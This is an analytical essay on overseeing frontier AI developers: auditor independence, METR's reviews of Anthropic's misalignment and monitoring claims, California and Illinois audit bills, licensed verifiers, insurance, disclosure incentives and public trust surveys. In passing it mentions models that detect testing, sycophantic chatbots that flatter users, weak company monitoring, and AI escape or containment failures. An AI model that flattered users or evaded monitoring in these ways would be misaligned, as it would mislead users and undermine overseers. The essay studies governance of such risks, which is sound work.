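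Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. The plants responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator once it had accurate figures. Some auditors worked under both arrangements during the same period, and they reported more truthfully at the plants that had not hired them. Since these were the same people, the difference probably came from their incentives rather than their character.

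The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Random assignment might have achieved little without back-checks, since an auditor with no client to please could still save effort by inventing readings.

The scheme would be difficult to copy for AI. Random assignment requires a pool of roughly interchangeable auditors, and few organisations can competently assess a frontier model. Back-checks require something a second person can measure again. They would work for a capability test if the developer kept a copy of the exact model and the test settings, but much less well for a judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable, because two competent reviewers could honestly disagree.

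### METR and Anthropic

METR has gone further than any other non-profit in reviewing frontier developers from the inside, although an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, explained that METR had not meant to claim it had audited anyone or provided meaningful oversight. METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic are a good test of the five questions because their terms changed partway through the year.

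METR is more financially independent than most auditors of company accounts. It relies on donations and accepts no funding from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier developers. It does accept significant free use of the companies' models, which it needs for its research.

METR long depended on developers to decide whether it could assess their models, what it could access and what it could publish. For example, four developers chose to take part in its joint assessment of their internal models, which began in February 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), its access included the models' raw chains of thought (the text a model writes as it works through a problem) and non-public information about how the companies monitored AI in their own operations.

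METR had narrower access for the review it published in October 2026. Anthropic had argued in its August Risk Report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of that report. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed their review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions during the publication process.

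Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

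Anyone who read only the public report would therefore have thought the monitoring was better than it was. The episode also shows the limits of a review based on documents. The reviewers could see what Anthropic had written for internal readers, but not what it had missed or had left out of the internal version too.

The terms improved that month. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff would get access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six people had received company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic could still require redactions of some sensitive findings. But Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given up its veto over their conclusions.

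In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR reports that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

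This is a reasonable compromise if readers trust METR, but other experts cannot check METR's reasoning without the redacted evidence. METR acknowledged that much of that evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes one difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, and then added that exceeding a factor of two overall seemed "plausible". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

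The public statement accurately described Anthropic's best guess, but it left out how close and how uncertain that guess was. This omission matters because Anthropic's duty to obtain an outside review can depend on whether the pace of AI progress has doubled. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

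SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit, and also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

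The argument about authority is hard to rebut. A bank cannot ask its government supervisors to leave, whereas Anthropic could presumably end METR's access at any time, with some damage to its reputation. The argument about bias is weaker, because METR has repeatedly published criticism. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR (2026) found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automated research, and later published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report. A reviewer that wanted only to please Anthropic would be unlikely to do this. However, the published record cannot show what close acquaintances might have let pass.

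Reviews vary in depth, and a company can advertise a brief one as though it were thorough. An early 2026 proposal for "frontier AI auditing" defines four AI Assurance Levels to prevent this. They range from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of particular systems, to AAL-4, continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. The proposal recommends AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. METR's October review relied entirely on Anthropic's own report, so it would rank near the bottom at best. A permanent team with an employee's access could eventually go much deeper.

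A level on this scale measures how thoroughly the auditors looked, so it does not guarantee safety. It also does not settle who should choose or pay the auditors. METR staff have helped with a separate standard, AEF-1, on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). A shared standard like this would at least let readers compare reviews without studying the contract for each one.

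### From voluntary reviews to legal duties

California has come close to requiring audits more than once. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. According to the California Legislature's summary, the attorney general could have demanded the unredacted report. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Legislators cut this requirement before passing the bill in September.

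Illinois has since enacted the audit requirement that California dropped. When annual audits begin in 2028, auditors will have access to unredacted materials. But the developer must obtain the audit, so it will normally choose and pay the auditor, as in Gujarat before the experiment. The auditor will also mostly be checking whether the developer complies with its own rules.

Two California bills tried to create a profession of AI auditors. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), that bill set up a process for auditors to enrol with a state agency and minimum standards for audits that other state laws require. It would not by itself have required any developer to undergo an audit. SB 813 would have let developers earn protection from lawsuits by meeting the standards of a state-accredited private body. In June 2026 the sponsors announced they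 were amending the bills to work together, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026). SB 813 then failed.

On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had also sponsored AB 1405, introduced a more ambitious bill, AB 1, the ASSURE Act. It would add to SB 53 "independent oversight of large frontier developers through state-assigned embedded evaluators" (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026). Developers would count as large if they spent more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Developers would also have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally, and the Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or disclose information about one.

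The important change is that the state would assign evaluators under AB 1, whereas Anthropic chose METR and decided how much it could see. The evaluators would also work inside the company, where they might notice a missing test before a launch instead of reading about it the following year. California's method of assignment would be close to the Gujarat experiment's, but the experiment suggests that the state should also protect the evaluators' pay from the developer's influence and repeat some of their work.

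Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, strongly endorses the bill on the expectation that legislators will fix its technical problems, and summarises it as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and "actual enforcement". The California Department of Justice, which has to prove breaches of SB 53, is among the bill's sponsors. On-site evaluators could give the department evidence that it now has to subpoena.

### Licensed private verifiers

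States might struggle to hire enough people who can assess frontier models, because AI companies pay far more for the same skills. They could license private organisations to do the checking.

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls her version "regulatory markets". The government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators that compete to achieve them. Developers must buy oversight from one of these regulators. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary version. Developers that opt in and meet a heightened standard of care would be protected from tort liability (the duty to compensate people they harm) when customers misuse their models.

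Ball argues that a central regulator would be too slow. He estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves by about 400% a year, so a capability that is expensive today may be cheap and widespread within twelve months. Competing private bodies could try different technical standards and revise them faster than a legislature could. They could also pass safety information between developers, since exchanging it directly might raise antitrust problems.

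He would certify companies instead of individual models, and cover everything a company develops, including models that only its own staff use. This would avoid one of the larger gaps in SB 53. Certifying companies also makes sense because developers now update models so often that a certificate could soon apply only to a version nobody uses.

Supporters say the scheme would separate the roles that self-regulation combines. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes the builder, the tester and the standard-setter as three separate entities. Fathom is not a neutral source, because it is a non-profit that promotes these schemes and turned Ball's idea into model legislation.

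Governments have begun to adopt the idea. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that Connecticut has created a pilot that lets the state approve up to five verification organisations, whose certificates would help companies in court but not fully protect them. The federal FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers.

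Even when the three roles are separate, the builder can still hire the tester. AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them, giving those organisations a financial reason to lower their standards.

Invented numbers show how much the choice could matter. Suppose that three licensed verifiers would detect a careless developer with probabilities of 80%, 50% and 10%. If the state assigned one at random, the developer would face an average chance of detection of

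(0.80 + 0.50 + 0.10) / 3 ≈ 47%

If the developer could choose its verifier and knew the verifiers' reputations, it would choose the lenient one and face 10%. The strict verifiers would lose business and might relax their own tests to survive. Competition between verifiers improves standards only if the customer wants a strict one.

A careful developer could pay extra for a stricter certificate if large clients or courts recognised the difference. Ball's design also includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, including the government's power over licences. If a verifier lost its licence for being lax, its clients would risk losing their legal protection, which gives them some reason to avoid a verifier with a poor reputation.

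Company accounting is a partial precedent. Listed companies still pay their auditors, but American law requires a board committee, rather than the managers, to hire them, and the PCAOB inspects the auditors' work. Those inspections serve much the same purpose as Gujarat's back-checks. They work only because the inspectors can open the audit files and understand them, so a state that licensed AI verifiers would still need some experts of its own.

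The state could also keep private verifiers but assign them itself, instead of letting developers choose, and pay them from an industry levy. This is essentially what the researchers did in Gujarat. It would answer most of the objection about referees, but it would also remove much of the competition Hadfield and Ball want, since verifiers would no longer win business by offering better standards.

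### Insurance as an alternative

AI Frontiers instead proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance. A verifier that certifies a dangerous company keeps its fee, at least until somebody notices. An insurer would have to pay for the harm if it underestimated the danger, so it would have a direct financial reason to inspect its clients and charge careless ones more.

Insurers can have better incentives than the companies they insure. A writer at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) compares this with fire insurance. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours but gets nothing from them in return, so the homeowner may spend too little. An insurer that covers most of the street saves money on every house, so it has more reason to pay for prevention. Similarly, an insurer that covered several AI developers might value research into containing agents, even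 if each developer would prefer its rivals to fund that research.

The argument works best for moderate losses. Suppose a catastrophe costing $500 billion has a 0.2% chance of happening each year, and a developer's policy pays at most $5 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected payment is only $10 million. A safety measure that halved the risk would save the public $500 million a year and the insurer $5 million, so the insurer would not insist on it if it cost $50 million. Legislators probably could not fix this simply by requiring a larger policy, since Anthropic has warned investors that the whole industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe.

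Insurers also lack the data on how often losses occur and how severe they are that they need to set prices, and they have been pulling back from AI, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. CSIS proposes a federal incident database to supply the data. For catastrophic losses, it suggests that Congress prepare a government backstop modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, under which American nuclear operators carry private insurance and share the cost of a larger accident. A backstop would make the market possible, but if taxpayers covered the worst losses, insurers would have less reason to prevent them.

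Supporters of insurance can reply that smaller accidents and catastrophes often have the same causes. An insurer worried about another break-in like the one at Hugging Face would want reliable containment and monitoring, which would also help against a much worse escape. The argument is plausible for loss of control and cyberattacks. It is less convincing for biological weapons, where insurers may have no small claims to learn from.

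CSIS recommends licensing verification organisations alongside its other measures. Insurers could also use these organisations' reports to set premiums. But insurance works less well with the version in which certificates shield developers from lawsuits, because an insurer has no reason to worry about a customer's misuse of a model if the certified developer cannot be sued for it.

### An audit against a weak framework

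An auditor who is independent in every other respect can still reveal little if the company wrote a weak standard. A developer that promises outside testing before each of ten releases and skips it once may get a worse report than one that promises "appropriate testing" and tests four of its ten models. Readers who saw only the results would then put more trust in the developer that tested less.

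A clean report is weak evidence of compliance if a careless company would get one too. More access does not help much, because an auditor who read every log and interviewed every engineer could still have no firm rule to compare the findings with.

The Gujarat experiment worked partly because the state had set numerical pollution limits. If each plant had written its own, the reformed auditors might have truthfully reported that every plant complied, and the regulator would have had no reason to act. Honest auditing could even have made matters worse over time, because plants that expected accurate measurements would have wanted looser limits. Illinois developers will be in a similar position in 2028, and they have more than a year to make their firm commitments vaguer.

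Auditors could reduce this problem by reporting on the framework as well as on compliance. An auditor might state that a framework contains 40 commitments, that only 12 are precise enough to test, and that the company kept 11 of those. Readers would learn much more from this than from a pass, and it would embarrass a company that had made nearly all its commitments untestable. METR's reviews go further, because they assess whether Anthropic's evidence supports its conclusions about risk. A company can do badly in a review like that even if it fully follows its own policy.

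Some advocates of licensed verifiers would set the company's promises aside. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article by someone at Fathom, describes verification as "an independent crash test" of the products rather than an audit of whether a lab kept its word. Such a test would treat developers alike whether their promises were vague or precise. But somebody has to decide how severe the test should be and how much damage is acceptable. Car regulators can measure the forces on a dummy, but there is not yet an agreed measure of how close a model is to causing a catastrophe. If the verifier made those choices and the developer could pick its verifier, the developer would again have considerable influence over its own standard.

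## Trust and trustworthiness: what the public can learn from documents

Most people will never read a safety framework or an audit of one, but they still have to decide how far to rely on the companies that build AI. Their trust in a developer is different from the developer's trustworthiness and its legitimacy. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a developer. A developer is trustworthy if it is honest, competent and reliable. Legitimacy is a right to decide, for example, whether to release a risky model. Commentators often conflate the three by treating the public's decision as a problem of low trust that better documentation would fix.

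A careful developer that nobody has heard of is trustworthy but not trusted, while good advertising may lead people to trust a careless one. Even a developer that is both trusted and trustworthy might have no right to decide how much risk of catastrophe other people should live with.

### Well-placed trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks raising trust is the wrong goal. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she argues for "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust". The people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted him too much. People can also be too suspicious. In a 2009 lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill mentions parents who refused the MMR vaccine and so exposed their children to measles.

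A poll of average trust in AI developers is weak evidence of whether people trust the right ones. Suppose half of all developers are careful and half are careless. If 40% of people trusted every developer and the rest trusted none, average trust would be 40%. It would also be 40% if 80% of people trusted the careful developers and nobody trusted the careless ones. The second public is much better informed, but a pollster who asked only about "AI companies" would get the same result from both.

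It is hard to judge whether people are trustworthy because those who are not have to hide it. In daily life people learn whom to trust from repeated dealings, but they cannot do this with a distant institution whose work they do not understand. They need indirect evidence, and O'Neill sees audits as one way to supply it. An audit can help outsiders decide whether to rely on an institution, but it may fail to do so even when it gives the institution a reason to behave well.

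Her example is the medical consent form. Doctors must give patients paperwork so complicated that many cannot follow it. The signature protects the doctor from liability, but the patient might have trusted the doctor more after a short, honest explanation. A safety framework written to satisfy a state attorney general could easily have the same problem, protecting the developer legally while doing little to help the public decide whether to trust it.

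O'Neill also points out that British institutions spent decades adding reports, targets and audits while polls mostly showed trust falling. She suspects that ordinary people could not use much of the new evidence. That is plausible, but trust may also have fallen for other reasons, such as increased scrutiny uncovering more failures. In that case, some of the lost trust had been misplaced.

### Reasons and the right to decide

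In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) uses a definition of legitimacy from political theory, under which people in authority must be able to justify their decisions with reasons that those bound by them can understand and could reasonably accept. He adds a separate test, non-domination, which requires that the people affected have a practical way to challenge a decision. Rost rated six existing arrangements, from sentencing software in American courts to the voluntary commitments of frontier developers, and found that these two requirements came under strain more consistently than the ability to correct or shut down a system. He was the only rater, and he offers the pattern as a hypothesis.

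A document can help with the first requirement. Anthropic's Risk Reports, for example, give the public the company's reasoning to examine. But a reader who finds that reasoning poor cannot overrule the company's decision.

### Seeing a system and knowing it

*Seeing without knowing*, by Ananny and Crawford, disputes two assumptions that advocates of transparency often make: that seeing inside a system lets people understand it, and that understanding it lets them hold somebody to account. The paper lists ten limits of transparency as an ideal. Exposure achieves little against an organisation that nobody can punish or shame. Disclosure can also hide information, as when an organisation that must share its records prints everything on hundreds of reams of paper. Transparency leaves individuals to find the information, interpret it and work out what it means for them, and there is little good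 evidence that it makes them trust the organisation more.

Ananny and Crawford want investigators to look across a system, at the people and institutions around the software, as well as inside it. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, even complete access to the model's weights would not have shown when OpenAI's staff adopted their narrow reading of the company's framework.

Disclosure works better for some systems than for others. Rost's simplest case is COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its maker keeps the method secret, but anyone with statistical training could assess the method if the maker released it. A frontier model that detects when it is being tested is much harder to assess, because access to its weights and training logs is not enough to predict how it will behave.

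Publishing these documents is still useful, because critics noticed most of the apparent breaches of AI frameworks by comparing one published document with another.

### Why silence should count against a company

Economists have an argument, now known as unravelling, that companies will disclose nearly everything even if no law requires it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981.

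Suppose four developers have safety scores of 80, 60, 40 and 20 out of 100. Readers know the four scores but not which company has which. Each company can publish its own score for free, cannot lie about it, and wants readers to think as well of it as possible. If all four stay silent, readers can only assume that each has the average score of 50. The company with 80 would therefore do better to publish. That lowers the average of the other three to 40, so the company with 60 would then do better to publish too, and so on.

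| Scores of the silent companies | What a sceptical reader assumes about each | Company with most to gain by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 80, 60, 40, 20 | 50 | The one with 80, which gains 30 points |
| 60, 40, 20 | 40 | The one with 60, which gains 20 points |
| 40, 20 | 30 | The one with 40, which gains 10 points |
| 20 | 20 | None |

Eventually every company except the worst discloses, so the public can infer from a company's silence that it is the worst. If AI developers behaved this way, the public could learn almost everything it needed to know from voluntary documentation.

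The result depends on each of the assumptions. Suppose publishing harms a company as much as losing 15 points would, perhaps because the details would help a thief or a rival. The company with 40 would stay silent, because it would lose 15 points to gain 10. Readers would put both silent companies at 30, underrating the company with 40 and overrating the other. Readers must also know that a company has the information. A developer that never tested a model for some danger has no result to publish, and outsiders may not be able to distinguish it from a developer that is withholding a bad result.

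The assumption about sceptical readers is probably the most fragile. Suppose that some readers are naive and go on assuming 50 about any silent company, while the rest reason correctly. If a tenth of readers are naive and only the worst company is silent, its average rating is

0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 20 = 23

so it gains three points by saying nothing. If 60% are naive, the company with 40 can join it in silence and get

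0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 30 = 42

which is better than publishing the truth.

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested voluntary disclosure with a laboratory game. A sender with private information chose whether to reveal it, and a receiver then acted on what the sender had or had not revealed. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, and on average they predicted this accurately. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback.

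That last condition matters a great deal for AI because the public rarely gets such feedback. Nobody routinely tells people what a system card left out, and the catastrophes in question are rare enough that a careless company may look safe for years. A laboratory game is much simpler than a safety framework, and specialist readers may learn to be suspicious, but the experiment gives little reason to expect that public pressure alone will make weak developers disclose their weaknesses.

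A legal duty to disclose would address companies' silence but could leave them free to write disclosures that are hard to understand. In the experiment in *Complex Disclosure*, senders had to report truthfully but could choose how complicated to make the report. They chose a complex report more than half the time, which benefited senders because receivers made systematic mistakes in reading complex reports. The researchers suspect that receivers either did not realise why a sender might complicate a report or were overconfident about their ability to understand it.

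A column on VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence". For AI, regulators could do this with a fixed form. If a developer had to answer the same questions for every model, and write "not tested" where that was the answer, readers could notice a gap without knowing the developer's framework. On such a form, OpenAI's missing risk tiers would have appeared as twelve blank boxes. Without one, somebody had to remember what the company had promised and look for it in three system cards.

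Wang and colleagues applied something close to the sceptical reader's rule when they scored the White House commitments. If customers and journalists routinely did the same, companies with something good to report would have a reason to publish it.

### What surveys find

Americans have little confidence in AI companies, and even less in the government's ability to regulate AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults conducted in February 2026. Asked how much confidence they had in American companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly", 59% answered "not too much" or "none", and only 8% answered "a great deal" or "quite a bit". For the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, the figures were 67% and 5%.

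The figure for companies was also 59% in August 2024. In between, several developers published or revised safety frameworks and California's SB 53 took effect. The unchanged figure is weak evidence about the value of documents, because most respondents had presumably never seen one. But AI experts were not much more confident. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), a paper that argues for independent certification, cites a 2025 Pew report in which 55% of the experts surveyed had little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly.

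Confidence in the government's regulation of AI seems to depend partly on who is in power. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that between 2024 and 2026 the share with little or no confidence rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. The presidency changed hands in that period, and neither group was likely to be reacting to a change in regulators' competence.

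Other pollsters get similar results about companies. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30% to 20%. Gallup's question covers any business that uses AI, so a respondent might have been thinking of a bank or an employer rather than OpenAI.

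Americans are much keener on independent testing of AI systems than on testing by the companies that develop them. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall, 2025) reports the results of a nationally representative Gallup survey. When respondents could choose more than one answer on who should test AI systems before release, 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% each company. Only 16% thought each company should be allowed to write its own rules, while 54% wanted the government to write them and 53% wanted companies to agree on a shared set.

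Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found even broader support among 1,690 adults in June. 89% supported making AI companies publish safety test results for their strongest models, and the same share supported independent review before deployment. These questions mentioned no trade-off, so the answers show that few people object but not how much they would give up. Gallup did mention one, and 80% wanted the government to maintain rules on safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly.

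An experiment can measure how people trade off policy goals better than a list of popular proposals can. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each person chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals that varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether the government or technology firms were in charge, and whether they were national or international. Proposals that put safety first had a 12-point advantage over those that put innovation first. The advantage of government control over control by technology firms was only about a quarter as large.

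The preference for government came from respondents in China, Germany, Britain and the United States. Respondents in Brazil slightly preferred self-regulation by technology firms, and those in India and South Africa had no clear preference. On average, people preferred government when the proposals concerned AI in policing and warfare, but not when they concerned AI at work. The experiment suggests that the public cares more about getting safety than about who provides it, although it did not cover catastrophic risks from frontier models and so bears only indirectly on safety frameworks.

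The American surveys appear to contradict each other. More people lack confidence in the government than in companies, yet when Verasight asked who should generally have the final say in a dispute over safety, 49% chose the government, 16% chose the companies, and 35% were not sure. The answers are compatible if people separate trust from legitimacy. A voter can expect regulators to do a poor job and still think the decision belongs to them, because voters can replace the politicians whom regulators answer to. This is only one possible explanation, since the surveys used different samples and neither asked for reasons.

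### Whether labels and certificates change anything

Certification is supposed to spare people from having to judge an AI system themselves. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance through an online bank. One group had an automated adviser and no further information about it. A second was told that a reliable agency had certified the adviser's processes as unbiased. A third was told of a mathematical proof that the adviser would take account of their preferences. The fourth had a certified human adviser, whom they dealt with remotely.

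The assurances made almost no difference to trust. People with the proven adviser invested more at the median, but the researchers treat this as a descriptive difference and not a reliable effect. News of how the investment had turned out did change people's minds. The participants were only imagining the money, and a proof that an adviser respects a client's wishes does not guarantee a profit. Still, it is a little alarming that they gave the most weight to some of the weakest evidence available, since a single result in a volatile market is mostly luck, while the proof covered every possible customer.

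Earlier results are mixed. Tausch and colleagues cite two studies, one of them on AI certificates, in which labels had no effect on trust, and a third in which seals on shopping websites raised it. One suggested explanation is a "tipping point", where a label may reassure people about a system they doubt but add nothing once they trust it. If so, certificates will have the most effect on trust in the systems people are most suspicious of, and it matters a great deal whether that suspicion is justified.

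The public also cares who issues a label. In interviews reported in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), the most popular idea was a label from an unbiased third party, and one interviewee wanted a central authority so that companies could not make up their own labels. Whether a third party is unbiased depends on who picks and pays it, which labels don't usually show.

To find out whether a certificate misleads people, researchers would need to put the same one on a good system and a bad one. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) proposes this kind of test. If people trust both systems about equally, the certificate is not helping them tell the difference. Tausch and colleagues varied the assurance but not the quality of the adviser behind it, so they did not run this test.

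The closest evidence comes from the opposite case, where an untrustworthy system carries an honest warning. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a study in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter them. Some saw no label, some were told only that it was an AI, some were told that it was sycophantic, and some were also told how this could affect them.

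Telling people that the chatbot was an AI had no measurable effect. The two stronger warnings lowered trust slightly, by up to 0.18 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person who saw the warning would have about a 55% chance of trusting the chatbot less than a randomly chosen person who did not, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect. The warnings had even less influence on how far people followed the chatbot's advice. People who saw the warnings also felt just as understood and cared for as people who saw no label.

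The experiments suggest that a line of text about an AI system, whether reassuring or alarming, does little to change people's behaviour. This limits both the harm a dishonest certificate can do and the usefulness of an honest one. It also means that a regulator cannot fulfil its duty to the public by requiring companies to disclose a danger and leaving users to protect themselves.

### The people who read on everyone else's behalf

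The public mostly learns about frontier AI from journalists, watchdog groups and auditors. *Transparent to whom* argues that algorithms cannot be held to account without a "critical audience", and these groups are its most likely members. They can specialise, and they get the repeated feedback that most receivers in Jin and colleagues' experiment needed. For example, the public heard about OpenAI's admission on page 29 of the GPT-5.3-Codex system card through the Midas Project, which had read the document.

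People who rely on intermediaries must still decide whether to trust them. Gallup (2026) found in June that 17% of Americans had "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of confidence in newspapers and 14% in television news, compared with 20% in large technology companies. Independent experts are more popular in general, but most people would not recognise the names of the organisations that review AI developers or know how close they are to the companies. Disagreements among auditors can also reduce trust in them. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes interviews with AI auditors which suggested that the variety of audit methods, together with gaps in users' knowledge, can reduce trust in the systems audited. The paper recommends monitoring the auditors and explaining their work better.

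Every checker could need another checker, and this could go on forever. O'Neill accepts this in a lecture published by the University of Cambridge, arguing that people need trust because every guarantee is incomplete. But the regress is less serious when several intermediaries can look at the same document. A reader who distrusts the Midas Project can open the system card at page 29, or see whether a journalist or a rival company reads it differently.

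Journalists often have only a few hours and no technical staff, so they need claims specific enough to be checked and found false. xAI's promise not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a named benchmark met this need very well, whatever its merits as a safety measure, because anyone could compare it with the published score. "We apply proportionate mitigations" gives a journalist nothing to check. A short statement of which tests the company did not run would be just as valuable, since outsiders can hardly report an omission they don't know about.

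Watchdogs track companies over months and compare them, so they need dated copies of every version of a document, and definitions that stay the same from one release to the next. Otherwise they may miss a promise that a company has quietly dropped. Auditors with access to a company's internal records need each public claim to identify the specific model, test and record it refers to, so that they can check the claim the public read.

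Intermediaries have to simplify, which can mislead people. O'Neill's example is the school league table, which is easy to read only because it counts good exam passes as if every subject were equally difficult. SaferAI's percentages for safety frameworks have some of the same weakness, since a developer can gain as many points for describing its governance well as for planning to contain a dangerous model. Readers can allow for this if the scorers publish their criteria and weights, as SaferAI did, but few people who see a ranking in a headline will check them.

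O'Neill warns against splitting information into two streams, audit for professionals and public relations for everybody else. Some separation is unavoidable in AI because full test results could help an attacker, but the public version should still lead a reader to roughly the same conclusion as the full one. Anthropic's public statement about how much AI had sped up its research was accurate but did not meet this standard, and the public found out only because METR had also read the private version.

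## Should the state require governance, and should it set the content?

Polls suggest that people want the government to have the final say over AI safety, but they don't show how people want it to use that power. A legislature has three basic options. It can impose no duty and let each developer decide whether to write a safety framework. It can require a framework but leave the content to the developer, as California does. Or it can set a standard, in the statute or through a regulator, and require every developer to meet it.

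The three options involve two choices, whether to require governance and whether to set its content. An argument about one may not apply to the other. For instance, the speed of technical change is a reason not to write a particular test into a statute, but it hardly justifies letting developers keep their own tests secret.

### The case for leaving it to developers

The argument for developer discretion goes roughly like this:

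1. Developers know more than anyone else about their models and how to control them.
2. Rules about AI go out of date quickly.
3. Standards set too early entrench poor practice and burden small firms.
4. Reputation and liability already give developers good reason to be careful.

Therefore, the state should let developers write their own safety rules, and perhaps should not require any.

People who accept much of this argument disagree about the last clause. Howell comes closest to opposing a legal duty in *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank. She argues that AI leaders should look for solutions within their own companies instead of leaving the problem to politicians. Her colleague John Bailey supports a legal duty. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), he calls mandated transparency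 "the right starting point" because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules. In a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues defend SB 53 on similar grounds, but they also want government bodies to verify companies' claims. Dean Ball proposes a voluntary scheme of licensed private regulators, in which companies that join would receive protection from lawsuits.

The premise that developers know more than officials is mostly true, because developers have the models, the raw test results and many of the people who understand them. This is a reason to impose some duty to disclose, since officials cannot learn what only the developer knows unless the developer has to tell them. Singer and colleagues treat informing officials as a central purpose of SB 53, which is supposed to generate evidence for later policy.

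A more serious objection is that developers have technical expertise, but some decisions in a safety framework are not technical. A virologist at an AI company may know better than any official how much a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, but she has no special authority on whether the public should accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of an epidemic in return for faster medical research. A defender of discretion could reply that officials who do not understand the measurements will choose a meaningless limit. That is a danger while nobody can estimate such chances well, but it is a reason to consult developers about the limit rather than to let them choose it.

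Governments can also hire experts, though they face stiff competition. One writer of the Carnegie report has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports. Another has joined Anthropic, and Ball, who advised on the report, has joined OpenAI.

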